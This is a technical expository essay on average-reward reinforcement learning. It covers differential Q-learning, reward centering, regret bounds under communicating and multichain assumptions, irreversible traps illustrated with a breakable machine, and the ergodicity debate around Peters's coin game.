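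Choosing a good reference is hard. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, tested RVI Q-learning on a queue in which customers of four priorities ask for one of ten servers and the agent accepts or rejects each customer. They tried all 88 state-action pairs as the reference. Pairs that occur often under good behaviour, such as accepting a top-priority customer when two servers are free, worked well, while pairs from states with all ten servers free, which hardly ever occur, worked badly. Identifying these common pairs in advance often requires already knowing much of the solution.

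Their own algorithm, differential Q-learning, needs no reference. It keeps a table Q and an estimate R̄ of the reward rate. At each step, the agent takes action A in state S and observes the reward R and next state S′. The algorithm then computes an error δ and uses it to correct both estimates:

δ = R − R̄ + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

The error is the new estimate of the action's value minus the old one. The new estimate is the reward minus the current average-reward estimate, plus the value of the next state. If the error is positive, either the action's value in the table or the average-reward estimate is too low, so the algorithm raises both. The step size α sets how far each error moves the action's value, and η sets how fast the average-reward estimate moves relative to it.

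A few steps with the unrepaired machine illustrate the updates when α = 0.1, η = 1, and every estimate starts at 0.

1. The agent works carefully and receives 0.8. The error is 0.8, so the entry for careful work and the rate estimate both rise to 0.08.
2. It works carefully again. The error is 0.8 − 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.72, and both estimates rise to 0.152.
3. It works fast and the machine survives. The error is 1 − 0.152 + 0.152 − 0 = 1. The entry for fast work rises to 0.1 and the rate estimate to 0.252.
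4. It works fast again and the machine breaks. The broken state still has a value of 0 in the table, so the error is 1 − 0.252 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.648. The entry for fast work rises to about 0.165.

The breakdown has made fast work look better. Afterwards the rewards are 0 and the rate estimate declines towards 0, which is the correct gain for a broken machine. The entry for fast work stays fixed because the agent never returns to the state where it could correct that entry. If the machine could be repaired, the broken state would acquire a low value over many breakdowns, and later updates would carry that value back to the action that caused the breakdowns.

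The proof that differential Q-learning converges uses the fact that each step changes R̄ by η times the change in one table entry. The total change in R̄ is therefore always η times the total change in the sum of the table. Apart from a constant, subtracting R̄ is the same as subtracting a multiple of that sum, so the algorithm is a form of RVI Q-learning on shifted rewards. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the environment be communicating. In the queueing task, over 30 runs of 80,000 steps, differential Q-learning's reward rate typically rose from about 2.2, the rate for accepting everybody, to about 2.6, against an optimum close to 2.7. The algorithm performed well over a wide range of α and η.

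The algorithm corrects the average with δ instead of simply averaging the rewards because the agent may be following a different policy from the one it is learning about. Wan, Naik and Sutton show this in the two-route example with differential TD-learning, a related algorithm that evaluates a fixed policy. The policy they evaluated chooses each route half the time and has a gain of 0.3. They generated the data with an agent that took the poorer route 90% of the time, whose rewards would average 0.22. By weighting each error for the difference between the two policies, the algorithm still brought its error in the reward rate down to zero.

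### Centering rewards under a discount

Reward centering, Naik's way of stabilising discounted learning, subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. The version Naik and colleagues recommend for general use updates this estimate with δ, as differential Q-learning does.

Centering keeps the learned values small. In the queueing task, ordinary Q-learning ended training with values of about 27 at γ = 0.9 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999, compared with 0.12 and 0.51 with centering. Naik and colleagues also added constants between −8 and 8 to all the rewards, which doesn't change which policy has the best average. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently from one variant to the next, while the centered version learned at about the same rate in all of them. In larger continuing tasks with neural networks, Wan and colleagues found that centering improved the reward rate on simulated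 robots by about 11% on average.

Centering suits only tasks without a real end. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average makes every reward 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

Traps cause a related difficulty for centering, which works because g/(1 − γ) is the same in every state. With a trap, this term differs between states. In the machine example under careful work, subtracting 0.8 from every reward gives the working state a value of 0, but gives the broken state −80 at γ = 0.99 and −800 at γ = 0.999. The gap between the two states grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent should know about this gap before it tries fast work, so no choice of constant can remove it without hiding the trap.

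### Convergence and deep learning since 2024

Much of the recent theory concerns step sizes. When values are stored in a table, each entry can have its own step size that shrinks with the number of visits to that entry (a local clock), or all entries can share one that shrinks with time (a global clock). The convergence proofs for differential Q-learning and differential TD-learning require local clocks. According to *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026), practitioners don't use local clocks, and the algorithms' inventors didn't use them either.

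*On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) shows that the gap matters by constructing a case in which differential TD-learning with a global clock can diverge. In *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, Chen and Nanda (2025) study a simpler algorithm, ordinary Q-learning with γ set to 1 and nothing subtracted. Its estimates may drift, but the differences between them can settle. With a shared step size, a seldom-visited entry can keep up with the drift only by having a larger error, so the differences are generally wrong. Local clocks correct this, and the mean squared error after k steps then falls roughly as 1/k. Chen and Nanda describe this as the first such rate for average-reward Q-learning from a single stream of experience.

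*Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a "lazy" form of Q-learning without assuming, as some earlier work did, that each update shrinks the error. The algorithm treats the environment as if it stays in its current state with probability one half at each step. This breaks up cycles like the loop of three states without changing the gain or the best actions. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples, compared with 64 and 512 times as many in two earlier analyses that also avoided the assumption. The result requires some state that the agent can reach from anywhere under every policy, which the unrepaired machine doesn't have. *Parameter-free Optimal Rates for Nonlinear Semi-Norm Contractions with Applications to Q-Learning* (2025) reaches optimal rates by averaging successive estimates,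 in a setting where the learner can sample every state and action at each update.

These theorems apply to tabular methods, and the evidence for neural networks is mostly experimental. Xu and colleagues built a deep version of R-learning for a network of 8 sensors and 24 users, where the agent has to keep users' information fresh without draining the sensors' batteries. They changed R-learning to update its estimate of the average reward after every action, not only those the agent rates best, and to use a slowly changing copy of the network to keep the targets stable. Its score over the last ten evaluations averaged −36.59, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They also ran a deep version of RVI Q-learning 30 times with different reference states, and its results varied greatly with the reference state.

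More recent designs adapt other deep methods. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, by Adamczyk, Makarenko, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, replaces the discounted objective in soft actor-critic with average reward. Soft actor-critic is a popular method for controlling robots that also rewards some randomness in the agent's behaviour. *EVAL* (2025) is based on eigenvectors.

Most of these learners keep a single estimate of the gain, but the machine example needs two, one for a working machine and one for a broken one. Work on the multichain case, where the gain can differ between states, has mainly concerned planning. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025), for instance, solves the gain and bias equations for a known model faster, partly by mixing each new estimate with the starting one. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* addresses learning. One of its methods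 approximates the biases by shifting the rewards by the gain and then applying a discount factor close to 1.

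## What average-reward learning assumes about recovery from mistakes

The convergence theorem for differential Q-learning covers only communicating environments. Its other conditions, listed by Kazemi and colleagues, include that the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often. In the machine example, the learner must therefore work fast on an intact machine infinitely often, so something has to keep repairing the machine. Most theorems about average-reward learning contain a similar assumption, usually stated as a condition on how the states connect.

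### Five classes of environment

Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, define four classes of environment for which theorists have proved results. Variants of the machine illustrate them.

An environment is ergodic if every policy keeps visiting every state. An example is a machine that occasionally breaks whether the agent runs it carefully or fast, and a mechanic who always repairs it. The agent can't avoid any state forever or get permanently stuck in one.

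In a unichain environment, each policy eventually settles into a single set of states, wherever it starts, but different policies may settle into different sets. If only fast work breaks the machine and the mechanic always repairs it, the machine eventually stays working when the agent works carefully, and keeps alternating between working and broken when the agent works fast. Neither outcome depends on the machine's initial condition.

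In a communicating environment, such as two machines with a walkway between them, some policy leads from any state to any other. This example isn't unichain, because an agent that never walks stays forever at whichever machine it started with. A weakly communicating environment may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good, such as a delivery crate that the agent arrives in, climbs out of and cannot get back into.

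The machine that nobody repairs is multichain because, under careful work, a working machine stays working and a broken one stays broken, which gives two sets of states that the agent never leaves. The two machines with a walkway are multichain by the same definition. The problem comes from multichain environments that are not weakly communicating. In weakly communicating environments, according to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, "mistakes can always be undone", except for behaviour in the states that every policy leaves. The paper's examples of environments that are not weakly communicating include one where a robot goes down a slope too steep to climb again.

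### Why every state has the same best gain

In a communicating environment, the best gain is the same from every state. Suppose it is 0.9 from state A. An agent in state B can travel to A first and then average 0.9 per step. Some policy is certain to get it there, because an agent that misses A can try again from wherever it ends up, and in a finite environment the journey takes a finite number of steps on average. The journey doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps, so the best gain from B is at least 0.9. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't be higher. The argument extends to weakly communicating environments, because the agent eventually leaves any states outside the communicating set for good, whatever it does.

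State B could be the result of any mistake, so no mistake in these environments can lower the best achievable gain, and there are no traps.

However, equal gains don't rule out permanent loss. Suppose careful work also breaks the machine, with probability 0.001 at each use, and nobody repairs it. Every policy now ends with a broken machine, so the environment is unichain and also weakly communicating. A careful agent earns 800 on average before the breakdown and a fast one earns 100, but every policy has a gain of 0. The broken state doesn't count as a trap, because the best gain was already 0 before the agent entered it. Papers on average-reward learning usually define regret as T times the best gain, minus the reward the agent earned. Here regret is never above zero, even for an agent that works fast from the first step. Assuming weak communication therefore allows a permanent loss if every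 policy eventually suffers it, and regret then doesn't penalize an agent for suffering it early.

### Diameter and span

When gains are equal, an agent can always recover its rate of reward, but this may take a long time. Theorists use two quantities to measure how much harm a recoverable mistake does.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter, D. It is the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy moves from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Suppose the mechanic repairs a broken machine with probability 1/k at each step, so that a repair takes k steps on average and a single state can represent the broken machine. If k = 1,000, the machine takes an average of 100 steps of fast work to break and 1,000 steps to be repaired, so the diameter is 1,000.

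The span, or the gap between the highest and lowest bias, measures the same cost in reward and is again 800 when k = 1,000. Bartlett and Tewari connect the two quantities by putting a price on the journey in the argument above. An agent in B can travel to A and then act as well as an agent that started there, so it is behind by at most the reward it could have earned on the way:

h(A) − h(B) ≤ g × (expected steps from B to A)

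If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span therefore can't exceed the diameter. The span can be much smaller, because the diameter also takes into account journeys that no sensible agent would make.

Bartlett and Tewari give an example with two states. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 − α per step and can try to leave, succeeding with probability ε each time. In the second, it receives 1 per step and can never leave. The diameter is infinite because the agent cannot go back, but the span is only α/ε, or 20 when α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. Being unable to go back does not reduce the agent's reward, since the second state gives more reward than the first. Weak communication therefore allows an irreversible transition, provided that it leads somewhere at least as good.

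As ε shrinks toward 0 in this example, the span grows without limit. At ε = 0 the agent can never leave the first state, whose best gain drops from 1 to 1 − α, and the environment is no longer weakly communicating. The machine example is similar. An agent with a broken machine can still achieve a gain of 0.8 for any finite k, but only 0 without repairs.

### Regret bounds and the price of a mistake

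The algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues analyse is called UCRL2. It keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and each transition probability, and works in rounds:

1. It finds the environment within those ranges that has the highest gain.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment until it has doubled its experience of some action in some state.
3. It narrows the ranges using the new data and starts again.

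Theorists call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty. If its optimistic estimates are right, the agent collects a high reward; otherwise, it gets data that corrects them.

The approach is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) explains that UCRL2 assigns the highest possible reward to any state it has never visited, and the highest plausible probability to reaching it. An agent that had never seen a broken machine would therefore assume that the broken state might give the highest reward, and would work fast partly to break the machine.

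With S states, A actions and T steps, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the main results are as follows.

| Result | Environment | Regret at most | Limit on the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues | Communicating | D·S·√(AT) | The diameter D, which the algorithm needn't know |
| Bartlett and Tewari | Weakly communicating | H·S·√(AT) | A number H, at least as large as the span, that the designer supplies |
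| Boone and Zhang | Weakly communicating | √(c·S·A·T) | Any c above the span, once T is at least c⁵ |

All three bounds grow as the square root of T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. The benchmark, T times the best gain, doesn't account for the starting state. A footnote in an earlier version of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is harmless in communicating environments, because the most reward any agent can expect in T steps differs from the benchmark only by an amount of order D, the diameter. The machine that always wears out has no finite diameter, so the footnote doesn't apply to it.

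The diameter or span appears in the bounds because a learner with slightly wrong estimates of the transition probabilities will sometimes end up in a different state from the one it planned for. Each time, it loses at most the difference in value between the two states, so the guarantee weakens as that difference grows.

Dai proves a version of the UCRL2 bound with its constant spelled out, which makes it possible to see how fast this happens. He replaces the diameter with κ, the most reward that an agent must expect to give up in travelling between two states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

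34 · max(1, κ) · S · √(A·T·log(T/δ))

The machine with random repairs has two states, two actions and κ = k. With δ = 0.05, the bound stays above T, and so above any loss the agent could suffer, until T reaches about 2.3 billion steps for k = 100 and 270 billion for k = 1,000. The required time grows slightly faster than k². The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and UCRL2 would probably do far better on such a simple problem, but over any fixed number of steps the bound guarantees nothing once repairs are slow enough.

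The main algorithm in *REGAL* is limited to environments whose span is at most H, so its designer must know in advance how much reward the worst recoverable mistake can lose. No finite H is large enough for the machine without repairs. Bartlett and Tewari also offer a version that doesn't need H, but Fruit and colleagues report a major flaw in its proof.

Boone and Zhang's algorithm is the first to achieve the best possible growth rate with a practical amount of computation and no prior knowledge of the span. However, it considers only biases whose span is at most T^(1/5), which is about 16 when T is a million steps. The span is 800 when repairs take 1,000 steps, so the theorem applies only after about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps, or about ten million years at one step per second.

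No algorithm can remove this dependence. Boone and Zhang cite a lower bound showing that every algorithm has regret of order √(c·S·A·T) in some environment whose span is at most c. If a repair takes as long as the whole experiment, the agent is no better off than if repair were impossible. In that case c can be of the same order as T, which makes the lower bound proportional to T.

Recent work makes the same assumption. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves the regret bounds for problems in which the agent must also keep a second long-run average, such as energy use, within a limit. Its proof relies on the existence, in any weakly communicating environment, of a policy that settles into a single set of states. Multichain environments may have no such policy, and the paper says they appear to be harder.

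### What "non-communicating" means

Fruit and colleagues handle only states that the agent can never reach, though their title suggests that they drop the assumption and they claim in the abstract to learn efficiently in any finite Markov decision process. In the game Breakout, for example, a wall of bricks with a hole only in the middle is a valid image, but no play from a full wall produces it. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the usual grid of positions and speeds includes combinations that the car cannot physically reach.

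UCRL2 does badly in such environments because it keeps trying to reach a highly rewarding state that it wrongly believes is reachable, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. TUCRL, the algorithm Fruit and colleagues propose, rules out an unseen transition once the agent has tried the action more than about √(t/SA) times by step t. With two states and two actions, this is about ten tries by step 400. Its regret then grows as √T and depends on the diameter of only the reachable states. However, Fruit and colleagues also prove that in these environments no algorithm can achieve regret that grows only logarithmically without first suffering linear regret for a number of steps that is exponential in the environment's parameters.

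For multichain environments, Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL therefore allows unreachable states but not traps. The machine without repairs violates this assumption because it can't return to working order once it breaks. Fruit and colleagues defend the weakly communicating version of the assumption as "fairly common in practice", giving the example of any problem with resets, such as an episodic one.

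### A safe machine and a dangerous one

Sublinear regret is impossible in general, even for fixed-start regret, which compares the agent with the best policy from the same starting state. Bartlett and Tewari say that regret guarantees are clearly impossible for general environments because the agent might start in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. That reason is too weak, because fixed-start regret does not penalize an agent for starting in a bad state, such as with a broken machine.

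We can prove this by comparing the machine without repairs with a safe twin that is identical except that fast work never breaks it. Both start in working order. The best gain is 0.8 on the dangerous machine and 1 on the safe one. Suppose a learner doesn't know which machine it has, and its regret on the safe machine grows more slowly than T.

1. Each careful step on the safe machine loses 0.2. The expected number of careful steps among the first T must therefore also grow more slowly than T.
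2. It follows that the probability of the learner working carefully for more than half of the first T/10 steps approaches zero as T grows.
3. On the dangerous machine, the learner sees the same states and rewards until the breakdown, so until then it makes the same choices with the same probabilities.
4. The dangerous machine survives T/20 fast uses with probability 0.99^(T/20), which also approaches zero. The learner therefore almost certainly breaks it within the first T/10 steps.
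5. After that it earns nothing, so its total is at most T/10. Careful work from the start would have earned 0.8T, so the regret is at least about 0.7T.

So no learner can have sublinear fixed-start regret on both machines. A learner that always works carefully has no regret on the dangerous machine but loses 0.2T on the safe one. A learner that randomises, committing to fast work with probability 0.2 and to careful work otherwise, still loses about 0.16T on each machine.

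The learner cannot safely test the machine before committing itself. Surviving 300 fast uses is good evidence that a machine is safe, because a dangerous one would survive that many only 5% of the time, but the same test destroys a dangerous machine the other 95% of the time. A smaller breakdown probability p doesn't help, because an equally convincing test takes about 3/p uses and is just as likely to destroy a dangerous machine.

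If the agent had a prior probability that the machine is safe, it could decide what to do, but it would be relying on that prior instead of learning. To maximise its expected long-run average reward, it should work fast if the probability is above 0.8 and carefully if it is below. Testing first has no long-run benefit. If the agent keeps working fast after a successful test, the result is the same as working fast from the start, and if it goes back to careful work, it has risked the machine for nothing.

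The "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues poses the same difficulty in a single step. If heaven gives a reward of 1 per step forever and hell gives 0, the action the learner is more likely to try could be the one that leads to hell, and in that case the expected regret is at least about T/2. As they put it, the agent can't neglect an untried action, which might lead to paradise, and can't risk it either. The two-machine problem is easier in some ways, since the learner has a familiar safe action and may get hundreds of uses to gather evidence. The learner still fails, because only the breakdown itself could identify the dangerous machine.

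Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the problem into three groups: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask a mentor for help. They place the work of Jaksch and colleagues in the first group. The prior knowledge could be, for example, an exact list of the actions that cause catastrophe, or one policy known to be safe.

The algorithms in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* use a different kind of prior knowledge, the transition graph, which records the states that each action can lead to but not how likely they are. They use the graph to divide the environment into regions within which the agent can always return to an earlier state, learn the best gain in each region, and then decide whether to stay or leave. The graph would be enough to tell the two machines above apart, because only the dangerous one has an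 arrow from fast work to a broken state.

But the graph doesn't show the rewards. Suppose that the state after a "breakdown" gives a reward of 0 forever on one machine and 1 forever on another. Their graphs are the same, and a lone learner can find out which machine it has only by entering a state it cannot leave. The paper notes that learning may need data from several trajectories, since a single one may never visit all the relevant parts of the environment. One agent can then break a machine, and another can use what the first learned.

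### Unequal gains

Dai's test for recoverability requires the best gain to be the same from every state, which the other assumptions imply. Every weakly communicating environment is recoverable, but so are some others. Suppose the agent chooses between two identical machines and a door then locks behind it. It can never reach the other machine, so the environment isn't weakly communicating, but the best gain is 0.8 from every state and the impossibility proof doesn't apply.

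Dai concludes that sublinear regret is impossible in irrecoverable environments because they contain states with lower best gains. This conclusion is too broad for fixed-start regret. If the agent can never enter the inferior states, as in Fruit and colleagues' examples, the environment is irrecoverable by definition, but the agent can still learn with sublinear regret. The definition is more useful when applied only to states that the agent can reach from its start. It also doesn't cover the machine that always wears out, which counts as recoverable even though nobody ever repairs it.

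For environments with real traps, Dai suggests letting the learner start many times, as with successive patients in a medical trial, and measuring regret over starts as well as steps. He conjectures that regret would then grow at least in proportion to the number of separate regions where the learner can end up, because it has to try each one.

Unequal gains also weaken the case for average reward over discounting. Kazemi and colleagues object that discounted solutions are sensitive to the starting state, which should not affect learning in a continuing task in the long run. Naik and colleagues add that a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again. Weak communication permits this, but it also requires that neither the starting state nor what the agent did there makes a lasting difference to the best gain. Yet an agent's long-run prospects ought to depend on whether a machine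 was already broken at the start.

The main advantage of average reward is that it gives each policy a single number, and without that condition it can lose this advantage. For example, a controller might start in either of two locked rooms, each with two levers. In the first room the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. If the controller cannot sense which room it is in, always pulling the left lever gets an average reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and always pulling the right lever does the opposite, so neither policy is better in both rooms. Naik and colleagues criticize discounting for this same partial ordering, and the obvious remedy is again to weight the starting states.

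A communicating environment guarantees that the *best* gain is the same from every starting state, but not that each policy's gain is. If one of the machines joined by a walkway gave a reward of 0.8 and the other 0.6, the gain of an agent that never walked between them would depend on where it started. Guaranteeing that every policy has a single gain requires a stronger condition, such as that the environment is unichain.

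### Goals that no finite history can violate

Some goals are easier to state as rules about a whole history than as rewards. Kazemi and colleagues translate such rules, written in a formal logic, into average-reward problems that differential Q-learning can solve. In this tradition, a goal such as "never break the machine" is called a safety goal because any violation happens at a definite moment, after which nothing that follows can satisfy the goal.

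The method accepts only absolute liveness goals. If an endless history satisfies such a goal, it must still satisfy it after any finite series of events is added to the start. This excludes "never break the machine", because adding one breakdown to the start of a perfect history produces a history that violates the goal. Kazemi and colleagues present the restriction as an advantage, "aligning naturally with the continuing setting", because a finite beginning doesn't change an average reward either.

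The method also depends on this restriction. The learner tracks its progress towards the goal with a small automaton, which can introduce a trap. For the goal "eventually the light stays on forever, or eventually it stays off forever", the automaton commits to one of the two and cannot switch. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its start for a penalty. A finite number of penalties leaves the average unchanged, and forgetting a finite part of the history does no harm to a goal of this type. If the goal were "never break the machine", the same action would erase the automaton's record that the machine had been broken.

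The closest goal to "never break the machine" that the method accepts is "eventually, the machine stays unbroken forever". If a mechanic repairs the machine, an agent can break it any finite number of times and still satisfy this weaker goal. Without repairs, one breakdown lasts forever, so the two goals are equivalent. But the method also requires a communicating environment, or a weakly communicating one for a narrower class of goals, and the machine without repairs is neither. Together, the restrictions on goals and environments mean that a single avoidable breakdown can never make the agent fail.

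## Expected reward and the reward of a single life

Discounted value and gain are both expected values, which average over all the ways a life could go, weighted by probability. An agent that plays ten thousand separate games can count on an average score close to the expected score per game, but an agent that is never reset lives only one of its possible lives. Some critics therefore accept averaging over time but object to averaging over lives.

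### Two senses of "ergodic"

The critics use the word "ergodic" in their objection, but they mean something different by it than reinforcement learning theorists do. A decision process with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, and theorists call the chain ergodic if it can get from every state to every other without being locked into a fixed cycle. The critics call a quantity such as reward ergodic if its average over time in one life equals its average over many possible lives at one moment.

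*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the chain is non-ergodic but the reward is ergodic. The agent stays in its starting state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step.

Their example in the other direction doesn't work. An agent moves at random between two states, receiving 1 in one and −1 in the other. They argue that the variance of the total reward grows without limit, so the time average need not equal the expected reward of 0. But after T steps the total is typically only about √T away from 0, so the time average, which is the total divided by T, approaches 0. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, also with Baumann as first author, proves more generally that in finite processes, if a policy settles into a single set of states and doesn't cycle, the average reward over time equals the long-run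 expected reward in almost every life.

### The coin game

The critics' best-known example comes from Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Mean wealth grows by 5% per round, reaching $105 after the first.

But as Peters points out in *The infamous coin toss*, one head and one tail take the same player from $100 to $150 and then to $90. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. In a long game, about half the tosses are heads, so almost every player's wealth shrinks at about this rate.

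After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents, roughly 0.5% of the original stake. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and the probability of that is about 14%. More than half of the mean comes from players who toss 71 heads or more, about one player in 62,000.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, propose finding a quantity whose changes are ergodic and maximising its expected change. This quantity is wealth itself if the gamble adds or subtracts fixed sums, and the logarithm of wealth if the gamble multiplies wealth. In the coin game, the logarithm of wealth falls by an expected 0.053 a round, so the player should refuse to play.

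Now let the player stake only a fraction F of current wealth. Mean wealth then grows by 0.05F a round, so a player who maximises it stakes everything. The typical player's wealth grows each round by a factor of

√[(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F)]

The growth factor per round is highest at F = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6% a round, and it falls below 1 when F exceeds 0.5. Gamblers call the rule of maximising this growth the Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956.

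### Training an agent to play

Baumann and colleagues trained a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, for 100,000 episodes to choose F. They then ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting from a wealth of 100.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
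| Change in a learned function of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Always staking a quarter of wealth would give a median of about 49,800, so the better agents still fell well short of the best policy. The first agent's mean looks poor only because 100 runs are too few to include the rare ones that end in great wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean was about 48,010. The agent had roughly met its objective, but a typical life under its policy ended in ruin.

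Using the logarithm requires knowing the rules of the game. The learned function doesn't. Let v(u) be the variance of the next change when current wealth is u. The function is then

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), integrated up to x

The transformation h compresses the wealth scale where changes are large, so that changes in h have about the same variance at every level of wealth. In the coin game, changes are proportional to wealth u, so their variance v(u) is proportional to u² and h is the logarithm. To estimate v, Baumann and colleagues plotted the squared changes from one run at full stake against wealth, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a smooth curve.

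They also tried the method on two simulated control tasks, with five runs each, and changed the equipment between training and testing. The transformation helped slightly when the pole being balanced on a cart was made twice as long. When a link in a robot arm was lengthened, the ordinary algorithm ended close to the minimum reward, while the transformed one still worked. These experiments test robustness in episodic tasks, where dropping the pole only ends the episode.

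The method isn't designed for traps. Its function depends only on the reward accumulated so far, and in the machine example a total of 50 is possible whether or not the machine still works. Baumann and colleagues leave functions that also depend on the state to future work.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* reviews two newer methods that also train an agent to win the coin game. Sheng and Baumann (2025) add an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective, computed from a sliding window of recent rewards. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2025) make the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it learns from the compounded result. According to the review, researchers have applied all three methods only to fairly simple environments, and nobody has a principled measure of how far the usual benchmarks depart from ergodicity.

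### Where the gap appears in average-reward theory

The coin game falls outside standard average-reward theory because its rewards grow with the player's wealth. Every positive stake has infinite gain, so gain cannot rank the stakes. In a finite process with bounded rewards, the gap between gain and the average reward of a single life depends on how many separate sets of states a policy might end up in. If there is only one, there is no gap. For example, an agent that works a repairable machine fast averages 100/(100 + k) in almost every life, which is also its gain.

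Expected reward and the reward of a single life also agree in the long run when disaster is certain to happen eventually. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* begins with a delivery robot that can take a safe route worth 80 points a trip or a quicker one worth about 89, which carries a 1% risk per trip that somebody destroys the robot. The paper presents this as a failure of expected reward, but expected reward favours the quick route only over a short run of trips. Always taking the quick route eventually destroys the robot, so, like always working fast on the unrepaired machine, it has a gain of 0, against 4 points a step for the safe route. If both routes make the same number of trips, even the plain expected total favours the safe one from about the 23rd trip.

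The gap opens when chance decides which set of states the agent ends up in. Suppose an agent can choose once between three options:

- a sure reward of 0.8 a step forever;
- a coin toss at every step, for a reward of 2 or 0;
- a single coin toss, for a reward of 2 a step forever or 0 a step forever.

Both gambles have a gain of 1, so an agent that maximises gain prefers either of them to the sure 0.8 and is indifferent between the two. With a toss at every step, almost every life averages 1. With a single toss, half of all lives average 2 and the other half average 0. The gain includes the permanent loss in full, but offsets it with winnings that an agent who loses the toss never receives.

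The machine example has a mild version of this. Taking one fast step and then working carefully has a gain of 0.792, which is an average over the 99% of lives that earn 0.8 a step and the 1% that earn nothing.

Repetition makes the problem much worse and recreates the coin game with bounded rewards and a trap. Suppose the machine's owner offers the agent 500 successive upgrades. Each has a 1% chance of destroying the machine for good and otherwise permanently raises the reward for careful work by 1.25%. Accepting an upgrade raises the expected gain by about 0.24%, so an agent that maximises gain accepts them all. Its expected gain at the outset is then about 2.6 instead of 0.8, but the machine has less than a 1% chance of surviving.

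*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* also considers a robot that might start work in either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ, and recommends a policy suited to wherever the robot is. That works if the robot can find out where it is before it risks anything. It doesn't help with the single toss, because the agent has to choose before the coin lands.

### The reply from expected utility

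Economists usually represent a dislike of such gambles by assigning each outcome a utility, which need not be proportional to money or reward, and ranking options by expected utility. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, argue that this needs no assumption about ergodicity and no "parallel universes". An expected utility is a score for ranking options, and nobody has to receive it. On this view, the single toss isn't objectionable just because no life averages 1.

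To refuse the toss, an agent needs a different utility function. If the utility of a life is the square root of its average reward, the single toss is worth the same as a certain reward of 0.5 per step, so the agent takes the 0.8 instead. Similarly, a player with logarithmic utility refuses to stake everything in the coin game, even for one round.

The utility function has to apply to the average reward over a whole life. Taking the square root of each step's reward would also penalise a gamble with a new toss at every step, even though that gamble is harmless in the long run. A planner can avoid this by finding the best gain in each set of states where the agent might remain, converting those gains to utilities, and maximising the expected utility.

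Doctor and colleagues also criticize growth rate as a criterion. Suppose a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power −200,000, which leaves practically nothing. The first has the higher expected growth rate, yet it leaves a tiny fraction of a cent, while the second yields $10 million with more than 99.9% probability. A defender could object that three rounds are too few to apply a long-run criterion, since the second process also leads to ruin over enough rounds. But Doctor and colleagues note that a similar example exists for any finite number of rounds, and a real agent's life is finite.

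Peters and Adamou, in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), answer the general point differently. They accept that their mathematics can coincide with that of expected utility theory, but dispute where the utility function comes from. In their view, it is the transformation that makes changes in wealth ergodic, so it depends on the dynamics of wealth rather than the gambler's tastes. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), deny that their theory is just a version of expected utility, citing laboratory experiments in which the two make different predictions.

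One such experiment, by Meder and colleagues, gave people 312 choices between gambles, with additive dynamics in one treatment and multiplicative dynamics in the other. People were more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each choice as if its result were paid out, when participants received only a final sum based on ten randomly chosen rounds. They also suggest that the multiplicative treatment was harder to assess, which would itself make people more cautious.

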